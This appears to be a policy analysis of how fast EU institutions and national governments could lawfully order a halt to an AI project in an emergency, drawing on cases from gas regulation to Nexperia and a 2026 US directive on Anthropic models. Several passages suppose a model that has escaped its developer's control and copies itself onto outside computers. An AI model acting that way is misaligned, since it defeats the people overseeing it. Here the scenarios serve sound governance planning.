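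Using Article 122 would be much harder to support if a model had escaped its developer's control but not yet damaged anything. Gas deliveries had already fallen when the Council acted in 2022. Here the danger would be to public safety, and the economic harm would only be predicted. The Council's lawyers say that the measures themselves must be economic in nature, because Article 122 belongs to the treaty's chapter on economic policy. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing in a personal capacity, has proposed a looser test, under which a measure qualifies if it has significant economic consequences. Halting a large AI developer would pass that test, but so would almost any strict safety rule for a large industry, which is a good reason to doubt that judges would accept the test without further limits.

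This weakness matters because an order to halt a project is most useful before the damage occurs, but ministers would have their strongest legal case afterwards.

A company would probably dispute the urgency by saying that the EU already has the AI Act and should use it. Article 122 applies "without prejudice" to other treaty procedures, and the Council's lawyers take this to mean that it must not be used to bypass the procedures meant for normal times. A Council measure would look unnecessary if the company had put the model on the market, because the Commission might already have the power it needed. But if the model existed only in a laboratory, the Act's exemption for research might leave the Commission with no power.

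Article 122 could fill that gap. Measures adopted under it do not rank below ordinary EU laws, so according to Mańko, a court cannot strike one down merely because it conflicts with such a law. The Council could therefore, in principle, halt a training run that the AI Act does not cover. The company would object that Parliament and the Council had deliberately exempted research, and that ministers were now rewriting the Act without Parliament. That objection would be strong against a general ban on some kind of research, but weaker against a temporary order covering one project whose AI was copying itself onto other computers.

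The Council could formally meet the requirement that a halt be temporary by setting an expiry date three months ahead. But the model would be just as dangerous when the order expired, unless someone had fixed or deleted it. The Council could extend the order, as it did with the gas regulation, which it adopted for one year and then kept in force until 31 March 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/1369*. For the Russian assets, it set conditions for ending the ban instead of a fixed date. With each extension, an AI halt would look more like permanent regulation, for which the treaties provide other procedures. The best justification would be that the halt gave Parliament and the Council time to pass an ordinary law. That takes 17 months on average, so a three-month halt would need five extensions.

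Even if a court accepted all this, the Council would have to show that it was acting "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". Some lawyers read that phrase as a binding requirement to weigh the interests of all member states. The phrase fits a shared gas shortage better than an order against one company in one country, although a model that could spread across borders would threaten every member state. The company's home government might also claim that the project concerned its national security, which the treaties leave to each state.

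The argument is plausible if AI is already damaging the economy in several countries, but weak if the order is a precaution against a model in a laboratory. Ministers might adopt the order anyway and let the courts decide later whether it was legal.

### Parliament's objection and the court cases

Members of the European Parliament have complained for years that Article 122 shuts them out. In a resolution of July 2023 on the pandemic, Parliament objected that governments and the Commission "had the upper hand", and called on them to use the article less. A year later it changed its own rules so that its president invites the Commission to explain any planned use of Article 122, if possible before the formal proposal. The Commission can ignore the invitation without making the measure invalid.

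Parliament took the dispute to court over SAFE. Its legal affairs committee voted by 20 to none, with three abstentions, to recommend a case against the Council, Eunews reported. The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises Parliament's application. Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy for the defence sector, so the Council should have used the treaty article on industry, which gives Parliament a vote. It also argues that the Council did not properly explain its choice of article. Parliament did not want to stop the loans, so it asked the judges to keep the regulation's effects in place even if it won.

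Article 122 is usually faster than an ordinary law, as its supporters say. Even SAFE took only 69 days, compared with an average of 17 months for ordinary laws. But Parliament can also act quickly. In March 2020 it helped pass the coronavirus investment law in 17 days, one day more than the Council alone took to pass the gas regulation. Excluding Parliament saves a lot of time when its members disagree, which is also when their votes would matter most. They might disagree about an order to halt AI work, but for a halt of a few weeks, Parliament could reasonably accept a vote afterwards, as national parliaments do with decree-laws.

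The courts have so far said little about the legal limits of the energy regulations. Poland asked the Court of Justice in 2022 to annul the gas regulation, arguing that measures affecting a country's choice of energy sources need unanimity (Notes from Poland, *Poland submits complaint against EU gas plan to European Court of Justice*, 2022). Poland later withdrew the case, and the court closed it in May 2025 without ruling on that argument (MLex, *Poland drops EU legal action backed by Hungary over gas demand-reduction rules*, 2025).

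Legal challenges to the windfall tax have got further. Energy companies brought them in Belgium, Ireland and Italy, and courts there referred questions to the Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 9 June 2026. On 22 October one of the court's advocates general, who advise the judges, concluded that Article 122(1) was a valid basis for the tax. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026), his reasons were that the tax was urgent, temporary, proportionate and economic, and part of a coordinated effort by the member states. The judges do not have to follow his opinion, and had only begun their deliberations when he delivered it.

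If they agree with him, the Council will have firmer ground for taking money from companies in an emergency. That would only partly support an AI halt, because a tax is plainly an economic measure, but an order to switch off a model may not be. The opinion also came four years after the Council adopted the tax, when the regulation was no longer in force. A company ordered to stop an AI project could ask a judge to suspend the order during the case. If the judge refused, a three-month halt would end long before the court ruled on whether it was legal.

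## How fast national governments act by decree or ministerial order

The Council's fastest energy regulation took 16 days and required a vote by ministers from 27 countries. A national government can act with the agreement of its cabinet, or sometimes of a single minister. In four European emergencies between 2010 and 2025, governments took between one and twelve days to issue a binding order. In June 2026 the United States took two days to make Anthropic switch off its two newest AI models, which is the closest any government has come to halting an AI project in an emergency. None of these orders stayed fully in force for more than 50 days, and a court later annulled one of them.

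### Decree-laws in Italy and Spain

Article 77 of the Italian constitution allows the government to issue a decree-law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. The government must present the decree to parliament the same day, and the two chambers have 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. If they do not, it loses its force retroactively. The president of the republic must also sign the decree, and can refuse. In February 2009, Giorgio Napolitano refused to sign one that would have stopped doctors from ending the artificial feeding of a woman in a vegetative state.

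Under Article 86 of Spain's constitution, the lower house of parliament, the Congress of Deputies, has 30 days to confirm or repeal a decree-law. The article also bars decree-laws that "affect" citizens' constitutional rights, which include property and the freedom to run a business, but the Constitutional Court has read this ban narrowly. On 23 February 1983 the government used a decree-law to expropriate Rumasa, a group of banks and hundreds of other firms. The court upheld the decree that December, on its president's casting vote. A Spanish government could therefore probably direct a decree-law at a single AI developer if it could show that the matter was urgent.

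A decree-law can bind people from the day it is published, so neither deadline delays the ministers. A three-week halt could end before either parliament had voted on it.

### Orders under existing law in France, Germany and the Netherlands

Germany deliberately has no decree-law in peacetime. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, the president could issue emergency decrees, and presidents did so more than 200 times. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and other basic rights until 1945. The 1949 constitution left lawmaking to parliament. Amendments in 1968 let a small committee of members legislate in its place, but only if the country is under armed attack or about to be.

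To act quickly, a German minister needs a power in an existing law. Parliament can delegate rule-making to ministers, but each law must state the content, purpose and extent of the power. On 4 April 2022, the economy ministry used the foreign trade law to put the gas company Gazprom Germania under a trustee. A company's objection to an order normally suspends it. To prevent that, the ministry usually has to declare the order immediately enforceable and give written reasons, but a court can still suspend the order.

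The French government needs parliament's authorisation before it can legislate by itself, so in an emergency it too relies on powers it already has. A 1955 law lets the cabinet declare a state of emergency for up to 12 days, after which only parliament can extend it. French judges have also accepted since the First World War that the government may go beyond its ordinary powers in "exceptional circumstances". A judge can rule within 48 hours on an urgent claim that an order violates a fundamental freedom.

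Dutch ministers can use old emergency laws, including the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which lets them give orders to individual companies so that essential goods remain available in an emergency. Countries with decree-laws also have standing powers, such as those Italy's data protection authority has used against ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

### Spain's air traffic controllers, December 2010

On Friday 3 December 2010, the Spanish cabinet adopted a decree-law that tightened the rules on air traffic controllers' working hours. At about 5 p.m., controllers began to leave their posts in large numbers, most saying they were ill. The authorities closed most of Spain's airspace at the start of a holiday weekend, and more than 600,000 passengers could not travel.

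That night the government put the military in charge of air traffic control, but most of the controllers stayed away. On Saturday morning the cabinet declared a state of alarm, the first since Spain adopted its constitution in 1978. Article 116 of the constitution gives the cabinet a standing power to declare one for up to 15 days, and only Congress can extend it. The decree placed the controllers under military command, so anyone who refused to work risked prison under military law. By mid-afternoon most of them were back and the airspace was reopening. The time to order was less than a day, and the time to effect about 24 hours.

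Under the 1981 statute on emergencies, the stoppage of an essential service justifies a state of alarm only when combined with another ground, such as a disaster or a shortage of basic goods. The government called the chaos at the airports a public calamity, though some lawyers thought this stretched the term. In 2016 the Constitutional Court confirmed that the ordinary courts could not review the decree, because it had the rank of a law.

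The emergency was obvious, and the government knew the name and workplace of everyone it needed to give orders to. Those people could also do what it wanted within the hour. An AI developer's engineers would be about as easy to find, and the threat of prison might well make them comply too. But the 1981 statute, like Article 122, would be easier to use after an AI system had done damage than before.

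### Italy's first Covid decree-law, February 2020

Italy detected its first locally transmitted case of COVID-19 partly because a doctor departed from the guidelines, which in February 2020 reserved tests for people with some link to China. Annalisa Malara, an anaesthetist at the hospital in Codogno, Lombardy, tested a 38-year-old man with severe pneumonia anyway, and the result came back positive on the evening of 20 February.

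The day after the test result, Italy's health minister and the president of Lombardy used existing health powers to close schools, public events and most workplaces in ten towns. The cabinet approved a decree-law on the evening of 22 February. It came into force on the 23rd, and the prime minister used it to issue a further decree sealing off eleven towns with about 50,000 inhabitants. Police and soldiers soon manned roadblocks. The order under existing powers came one day after the test result, and the order under the decree-law came three days after it.

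The government needed the decree-law because it wanted to do more than the health powers clearly allowed. Getting a law that fitted the danger took two days, but the weaker order was already in force during that time. The same sequence would suit an AI emergency. A minister could use any available power to keep the situation from getting worse, even if it covered only a building or an electricity supply, while colleagues drafted something broader.

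The roadblocks stopped people from moving but did not stop the epidemic. Researchers who later reconstructed the outbreak found that the virus had already reached most towns in southern Lombardy by the time of the first diagnosis. The government took two more weeks to close the whole country. Sealing one data centre would likewise not stop an AI model that had already been copied elsewhere.

Parliament converted the decree-law into an ordinary law on 5 March, after eleven days. On 25 March the government repealed nearly all of it with another decree-law. The original had allowed the authorities to take unspecified "further measures", and critics objected that this gave the prime minister almost unlimited power. The replacement listed the permitted restrictions and limited each one to 30 days at a time.

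### France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, May 2024

Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to give more residents the vote. Two days later, on 15 May, the government declared a state of emergency and Prime Minister Gabriel Attal announced a block on TikTok, which the authorities said rioters were using. The territory's public telecoms operator carried out the block, so the government did not need TikTok's cooperation. The block took effect almost immediately, although people could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

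The state-of-emergency law did not clearly allow the block. It lets the interior minister cut off online services that incite or glorify terrorism, and rioters' videos did not obviously do either. In court the government relied instead on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances. Digital rights campaigners, a human rights league and several New Caledonians asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. Its urgent-applications judge refused on 23 May because they had not shown that the matter was urgent enough. The government lifted the block on 29 May, after 14 days.

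The full ruling came on 1 April 2025, 321 days after Attal's announcement. The Conseil d'État annulled the block, but accepted that a prime minister may cut off a social network in exceptional circumstances even when no statute provides for it. It set conditions:

- The events must be especially serious, and the measure indispensable for dealing with them.
- No less restrictive technical alternative may be immediately available.
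- The block may last only as long as the authorities need to find and set up such an alternative.

The government had failed the last condition because it had imposed a complete block for as long as the unrest continued, with no fixed end date and no plan to replace it with a narrower measure.

A lawyer in Paris could use this ruling to draft an emergency AI order. The order would have to explain why no narrower measure would work that day, set an expiry date, and commit officials to looking for a narrower measure in the meantime. If a model were copying itself onto outside computers, for example, the government could halt the developer's whole computing cluster for a week, then allow the parts that engineers had checked to restart. Under the doctrine, officials might also avoid most of the search for a legal basis, which took so long in Brussels in 2022, though a judge would still have to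 agree that the danger was serious enough.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia, September 2025

The Dutch case is the only one of the four in which a government gave an emergency order to a single technology company. Nexperia, which has its headquarters in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought a majority of it in 2019. The official timeline, which the economy minister sent to parliament as Karremans (2025), *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, runs as follows:

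- 18 September 2025: The ministry receives the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, is improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company under his control.
- 25 September: The minister decides in principle to intervene.
- 30 September: After contacting the prime minister and several colleagues, he issues the order.
- 1 October: Some of Nexperia's directors ask the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to investigate.
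- 2 October: The court provisionally suspends Zhang.
- 4 October: China announces export controls aimed specifically at Nexperia.

The order came twelve days after the first reports. Zhang's transfers must have started earlier, so the time from the first transfer to the order was longer. Officials also had a head start, because the ministry had been talking to Nexperia about security concerns since late 2023.

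The order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) said the state was a supervisor that could block harmful decisions, and rejected reports that the government had taken control of the company. Ordinary production continued. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) said no minister had used the Act since 1952.

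The order would therefore be a poor model for a shutdown. The minister used the Act to keep factories and knowledge available, and an order to close a data centre would do the opposite. But he might be able to use the Act to stop an AI developer from moving its servers or trained models abroad, which would help while other authorities worked to halt the project.

The ministry put secrecy ahead of consultation. In Karremans (2025), *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*, the minister explained that the transfers he feared were more likely to go ahead if more people knew of the order in advance. Germany and Britain learned of it very early because Nexperia had factories there, and the Commission learned soon after. The public learned of it only on 12 October, when others disclosed it. A government planning to halt an AI project would have the same reason to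 tell almost nobody, not even the Commission.

The order worked through the head office's authority over its subsidiaries, so it depended on people who might not obey it. Karremans acknowledged that the board's cooperation was very important. Zhang, whose conduct had prompted the order, was still running the company when the minister signed it. The state supported the directors' case partly because suspending him would make cooperation more likely. A court, rather than the minister, changed who controlled headquarters on 2 October, 14 days after the first reports.

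The order never worked in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported Nexperia's complaint that its Chinese subsidiary had operated under Wingtech's control and outside the group's governance since October 2025. A multinational AI developer could split in the same way if its managers abroad had their own computers and a copy of the model.

China's reaction caused more immediate damage than Zhang's transfers had. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, then sent them to Asia to be cut, packaged and tested. After 4 October, its Chinese sites needed a licence to deliver chips to customers. Licences came slowly, chips ran short, and some manufacturers had to stop production. The order was meant to protect Europe's chip supply, but it had interrupted that supply within weeks. Karremans defended the decision by arguing that Nexperia's European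 production would otherwise soon have disappeared, though this can no longer be checked.

On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, he suspended it. He explained in a letter to parliament that China had begun to grant licences, that suspension would help the diplomatic talks, that the court's measures were still in place, and that the company no longer showed signs of the conduct that had prompted the order. Nexperia still had to tell the ministry if it moved production equipment or knowledge between sites. The court's measures still restricted Wingtech's rights as owner, so the suspension did not return control to it, as Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported the next day.

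### The Nexperia dispute in 2026

The ministerial order could last a year at most, so it would have expired by the end of September 2026 even without the suspension. The court case has continued. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026), on 11 February the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, ordered an investigation, and kept Zhang's suspension and the independent administration of Wingtech's shares in place. Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal* reports that an advocate general has since advised the Dutch Supreme Court to let five of the chamber's rulings stand.

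In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and demanded back control of the company. In August it announced that the court had frozen assets worth 2.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's rights over its patents and trademarks. Nexperia also sued Wingtech, the Chinese subsidiary and Zhang in the Netherlands, and put its losses at $2 billion.

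In its latest ruling, on 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing summarised in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court-appointed officials may now look for investors, possibly for a majority stake, though they deny preparing to sell one. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

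The order took twelve days, but more than a year later nobody has settled who will control the company. The dispute has been expensive for Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the supplies it lost.

### The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had put extra safeguards on Fable 5 so that customers could not easily use it for hacking. A method of bypassing these safeguards became public on 10 June. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It disabled both models for all customers worldwide that day.

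The directive was an export control, a restriction on who may receive sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. The department did not need a new law, and Anthropic obeyed at once, though it disputed the decision. The time to order and the time to effect were both two days, counted from the publication of the bypass.

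The US order targeted foreign nationals, but a worldwide shutdown was the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the ban covered foreign nationals both outside and inside the United States, including the company's own employees. If it had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving its American customers. But an address in Chicago does not show whether the user is American, and Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Business customers made this harder, since one account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities.

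Anthropic objected that the government had given it no written details. It believed the government was concerned about a narrow way around the safeguards, which it had seen used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and never explained them, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

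This is good evidence that a government can get a released model off the market in an afternoon if the developer runs it on servers it controls and chooses to comply. It is much weaker evidence about training runs, because the directive concerned access to two finished models and did not mention training. Anthropic only had to stop serving requests and kept the models, so it could restore access 18 days later.

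A training run would have been harder to stop. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, but American engineers training a model on American computers may not be exporting anything. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred foreign employees from the project, which would have slowed it without ending it. Problems would also have taken longer to detect. The Fable 5 bypass became public after the model had been on sale for one day, whereas outsiders cannot test a model that is still in training. Compliance would have been harder to check too, because millions of customers could see that Fable 5 was offline, but only an inspector or an insider could confirm that a training run had ended and that nobody had restarted it from a saved copy.

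### How long the orders lasted

| Case | Time to order | Time to effect | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, air traffic, 2010 | Under 1 day | About 1 day | Congress extended it; it ended after six weeks |
| Italy, Covid decree-law, 2020 | 3 days | About 3 days for travel, but the virus had already spread | Parliament confirmed it; the government mostly repealed it after a month |
| France, TikTok, 2024 | 2 days | About 2 days, except for VPN users | Lifted after 14 days; annulled after 321 |
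| Netherlands, Nexperia, 2025 | 12 days | 14 days at headquarters, never in China | Suspended after 50 days |
| United States, Claude models, 2026 | 2 days | 2 days | Lifted after 18 days |

The French case only partly supports the view that orders made quickly are more likely to be annulled. The TikTok block failed in court mainly because it had no end date and no plan for a narrower measure, and a lawyer could have added both in an hour. The court annulled the block ten months after it had ended, so a cynical minister could conclude that an unlawful order still works for the two weeks in which it is needed. But a company that lost a training run to an unlawful order would have a stronger claim for damages than a user who lost access to TikTok for two weeks, and other companies might be slower to obey the next order.

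Spain's Covid lockdown is a similar case. The state of alarm of March 2020 confined most people to their homes. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of it sixteen months later, in July 2021, ruling that the government had effectively suspended a right that a state of alarm only allowed it to limit. The government had used the faster power when the law required a different one, but people had already complied with the lockdown by the time the court ruled.

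The Dutch and American reversals are more worrying for an AI emergency, because no court had to rule against the orders. China responded to the Dutch order in four days, and the harm to European carmakers soon gave the minister a strong reason to back down. The US government withdrew its directive in less than three weeks. A government that halted an AI project would face similar pressure from customers, investors and perhaps the developer's home country, possibly while the model was still dangerous. Karremans could suspend his order with little risk because a court had already removed the chief executive and put the shares under independent control. A minister halting an AI project would need a comparable safeguard in place before giving way, such as inspectors in the data centre or a court order that kept the saved copies of the model locked.

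## Cases where national and EU authorities faced the same emergency

The Council took 16 days over a gas regulation and the Dutch minister took 12 over Nexperia, but they were responding to different problems, so these times are weak evidence about whether the EU or national authorities act faster. Comparing their responses to the same event is fairer. In every case below, a national authority issued the first order, and the EU followed between six hours and five and a half months later, sometimes without issuing an order.

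| Emergency | First national order | EU-level response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 12 March, early afternoon (Britain) | 12 March, evening: grounding | About 6 hours |
| Protective equipment, 2020 | 3 March (France) | 14 March: export permits | 11 days |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 30 March (Italy) | 13 April: task force, no order | 14 days |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 30 January (Italy) | 11 February: wider task force, no order | 12 days |
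| Meta and rival AI assistants, 2025–26 | 24 December (Italy) | 9 June: temporary order | 167 days |

### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second crash of the new model in five months. China and Indonesia grounded the model on Monday. Early on Tuesday afternoon Britain, then an EU member, closed its airspace to the 737 MAX, and Ireland, France, Germany and several other countries did the same within hours. Two Turkish Airlines flights on their way to Britain turned back.

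The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights of the model in Europe from 7 p.m. GMT that evening. EU law lets a national authority react immediately to a safety problem, and EASA also has a standing power to issue directives that bind every airline in the member states. Its staff could use that power without a vote by ministers or commissioners. Investigators had not yet read the flight recorders, so the agency did not know why the aircraft had crashed. It acted because it could not rule out that both accidents had the same cause.

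The directive also allowed airlines to fly an empty aircraft back to a base where engineers could work on it. An order to halt an AI project would need similar exceptions so that engineers could stop it safely, for example by keeping the monitoring systems running while they shut down a model.

Both levels look much slower, at 134 days each, if the count starts with the first crash, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. After that crash, EASA adopted an American directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying. Officials use a standing power quickly only once they believe the danger justifies it, and in this case it took a second crash to convince them.

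### Protective equipment, March 2020

By early March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy were running short of masks. On 3 March President Emmanuel Macron announced that the French state would requisition all stocks and production of protective masks, and the government issued a decree the same day under its public health powers. On 4 March Germany's economy ministry used the foreign trade law to ban most exports of masks, gloves and protective suits, including exports to other EU countries.

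The Commission spent the next week trying to persuade governments to lift such restrictions. On 14 March it adopted its own measure, the permit system under Article 5 that it later reused for vaccines. From the next day, companies needed a permit to send protective equipment out of the EU. France acted 12 days after Italy's first locally transmitted case on 20 February, Germany after 13 days and the Commission after 23.

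The orders did different things, so their dates are not exactly comparable. France took possession of masks, which the Commission could not do under Article 5. The Commission also adopted its regulation partly in response to the national measures, since governments had less reason to keep equipment at home once it could not easily leave the EU. Germany repealed its ban on 19 March, four days after the EU system came into force.

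The national orders took effect at once, but they often harmed other member states. The Swedish company Mölnlycke had about six million masks at its distribution centre in Lyon, including a million each for Italy and Spain. The French requisition stopped them from leaving, and France released some only after the Swedish government protested. Italy had asked other member states for masks through the EU's disaster-aid system. On 10 March its ambassador to the EU complained that none had sent any.

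### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for using personal data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after giving users more information and a way to keep their conversations out of training.

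The order stopped the service, but not all use of it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around blocks rose over the same period.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer, according to AFP's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025). They answered on 30 January. The Garante announced an urgent order the same day because the companies had said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza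 artificiale* (2025). They might have gained more time if they had waited until the mid-February deadline to answer.

This order had much less effect. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before, but people who had installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked for many Italian users. Anyone could also download the underlying model and run it on their own computer, which no order to DeepSeek could prevent. The same authority had used the same kind of power against OpenAI with more effect because OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy and controlled every copy of its model.

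The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities at EU level, set up a task force on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order. It published the task force's preliminary views more than a year later. On 11 February 2025 it widened the task force to cover other AI services and said it would create a quick response team for urgent matters. Neither decision required a company to stop anything.

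The Board can issue an urgent binding decision only if a national authority asks for one. Norway applies EU data protection law, though it is not an EU member. On 14 July 2023, its authority banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their behaviour. In late September it asked the Board to extend the ban across Europe, and the Board agreed on 27 October, 105 days after Norway's own order.

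Italy could act alone against both chatbots partly because neither company had its main European office in the EU at the time. OpenAI has since established one in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally lead a case against it. Italy could still issue an urgent order for its own territory, but the order could last no more than three months.

### Meta's ban on rival AI assistants

The WhatsApp dispute comes closest of these cases to a controlled comparison. Two authorities examined the same contract terms under the same treaty article, and both issued *interim measures*, which are temporary orders a regulator can impose before its investigation ends.

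On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to ban general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, leaving only Meta's own. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and both the Commission and national competition authorities can enforce it.

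The Italian competition authority, the AGCM, opened a procedure for interim measures on 25 November 2025 and announced its order 29 days later, on 24 December, as AGCM's *A576* (2025) records. The Commission opened its own case on 4 December, leaving Italy out because the AGCM was already dealing with the matter there. The Commission issued its order 187 days later, on 9 June 2026.

| Step | Italy | Commission |
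|---|---|---|
| Formal opening | 25 November | 4 December |
| Preliminary case against Meta | 25 November | 9 February |
| Meta's written reply | 5 December | 2 March |
| Second set of charges | None | 15 April |
| Oral hearing | 16 December | 5 May |
| Order | 22 December, announced on the 24th | 9 June |

The Commission's procedure began with a statement of objections, a document that sets out the case against a company. According to *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (European Commission, 2026), the company can then examine the investigators' file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing before the Commission and national authorities. The Commission must also consult a committee of those authorities before it adopts an order.

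On 4 March, two days after replying, Meta lifted the ban and offered rivals access for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee would keep rivals out just as the ban had, and sent Meta a second statement of objections on 15 April, according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026). The final order, described in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that had existed before October.

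#### Was Italy really six times as fast?

The Italian figure makes the AGCM look faster than it was. The AGCM had been investigating Meta since July over how WhatsApp promoted Meta's own assistant, and had inspected the company's Italian offices. It also questioned OpenAI on 20 October and Meta on 22 October, more than a month before the official count began. The Commission lost 42 days between Meta's change of policy and the second statement of objections.

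Adjusting for these differences narrows the gap, but how much depends on the adjustment. Without the 42 days of delay that Meta caused, the Commission would have taken 145 days. If Italy's count begins on 22 July, when the AGCM opened its original investigation, its order took 155 days and Italy was not faster. But that start date is too harsh on Italy, because Meta had not yet written the terms that the order suspended. The best starting point is probably 15 October, the first day both authorities could have known of those terms. From then, Italy took 70 days and the Commission took 237, or 195 without Meta's delay, which is nearly three times as long as Italy.

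The Commission's larger task explains some of the remaining gap in speed. Its order covered the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), while the AGCM's covered only Italy. The AGCM also allowed less time for each step of Meta's defence, but it did not skip those steps. Its order (AGCM, 2025) shows that Meta consulted the file six times, filed a written defence and attended a hearing. Meta replied after ten days in Italy and after 21 in Brussels. The AGCM decided six days after its hearing, and the Commission 35 days after its own.

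The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the speed of national authorities to lower legal thresholds and simpler procedures. Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, report that 15 national authorities apply the EU's test and 12 apply an easier one. Austria, for instance, requires no proof of harm. A lower threshold may help in those 12 countries, but it does not explain well why Italy moved quickly. The Italian statute uses the same words as EU law, which requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of "serious and irreparable" damage to competition.

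The Commission also had reasons to be careful. In 2001 it ordered the data company IMS Health to license a system to competitors, but a court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning, as Steptoe (2026) recounts. The Commission did not impose interim measures again until 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing certain exclusive contracts, 112 days after formally opening the case. The Meta order came next. It was quick by the standards of EU competition law, where full investigations last almost four years on average, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*.

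#### What each order achieved

Italy's order came three weeks before the ban would have removed existing assistants from WhatsApp. In most of Europe the ban took full effect, and the Commission's order came 145 days later. Such a delay could do permanent harm to a small company that depends on WhatsApp for its customers. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera made this argument for interim measures in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), warning that the market might otherwise have tipped before the investigation ended.

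But the AGCM's faster order, which required Meta to suspend the new terms, did not specify what access should cost. Meta complied by letting rivals stay on WhatsApp in Italy for a fee, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. When Meta offered paid access elsewhere in March, the Commission treated the fee as another form of exclusion. It extended its own case to Italy in April (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026), and its June order expressly required free access. The Commission had seen how Meta responded to the Italian order and could write its own accordingly. An AI developer might exploit a hurried order in the same way, for instance by ending the training run that the order named and starting a similar one.

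It is less clear whether the Commission's order worked as intended. The deadline for Meta to restore access passed in mid-June, but nobody had publicly confirmed that it had done so when Steptoe wrote its analysis. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach". Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May say the company filed an appeal in August. The Commission can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

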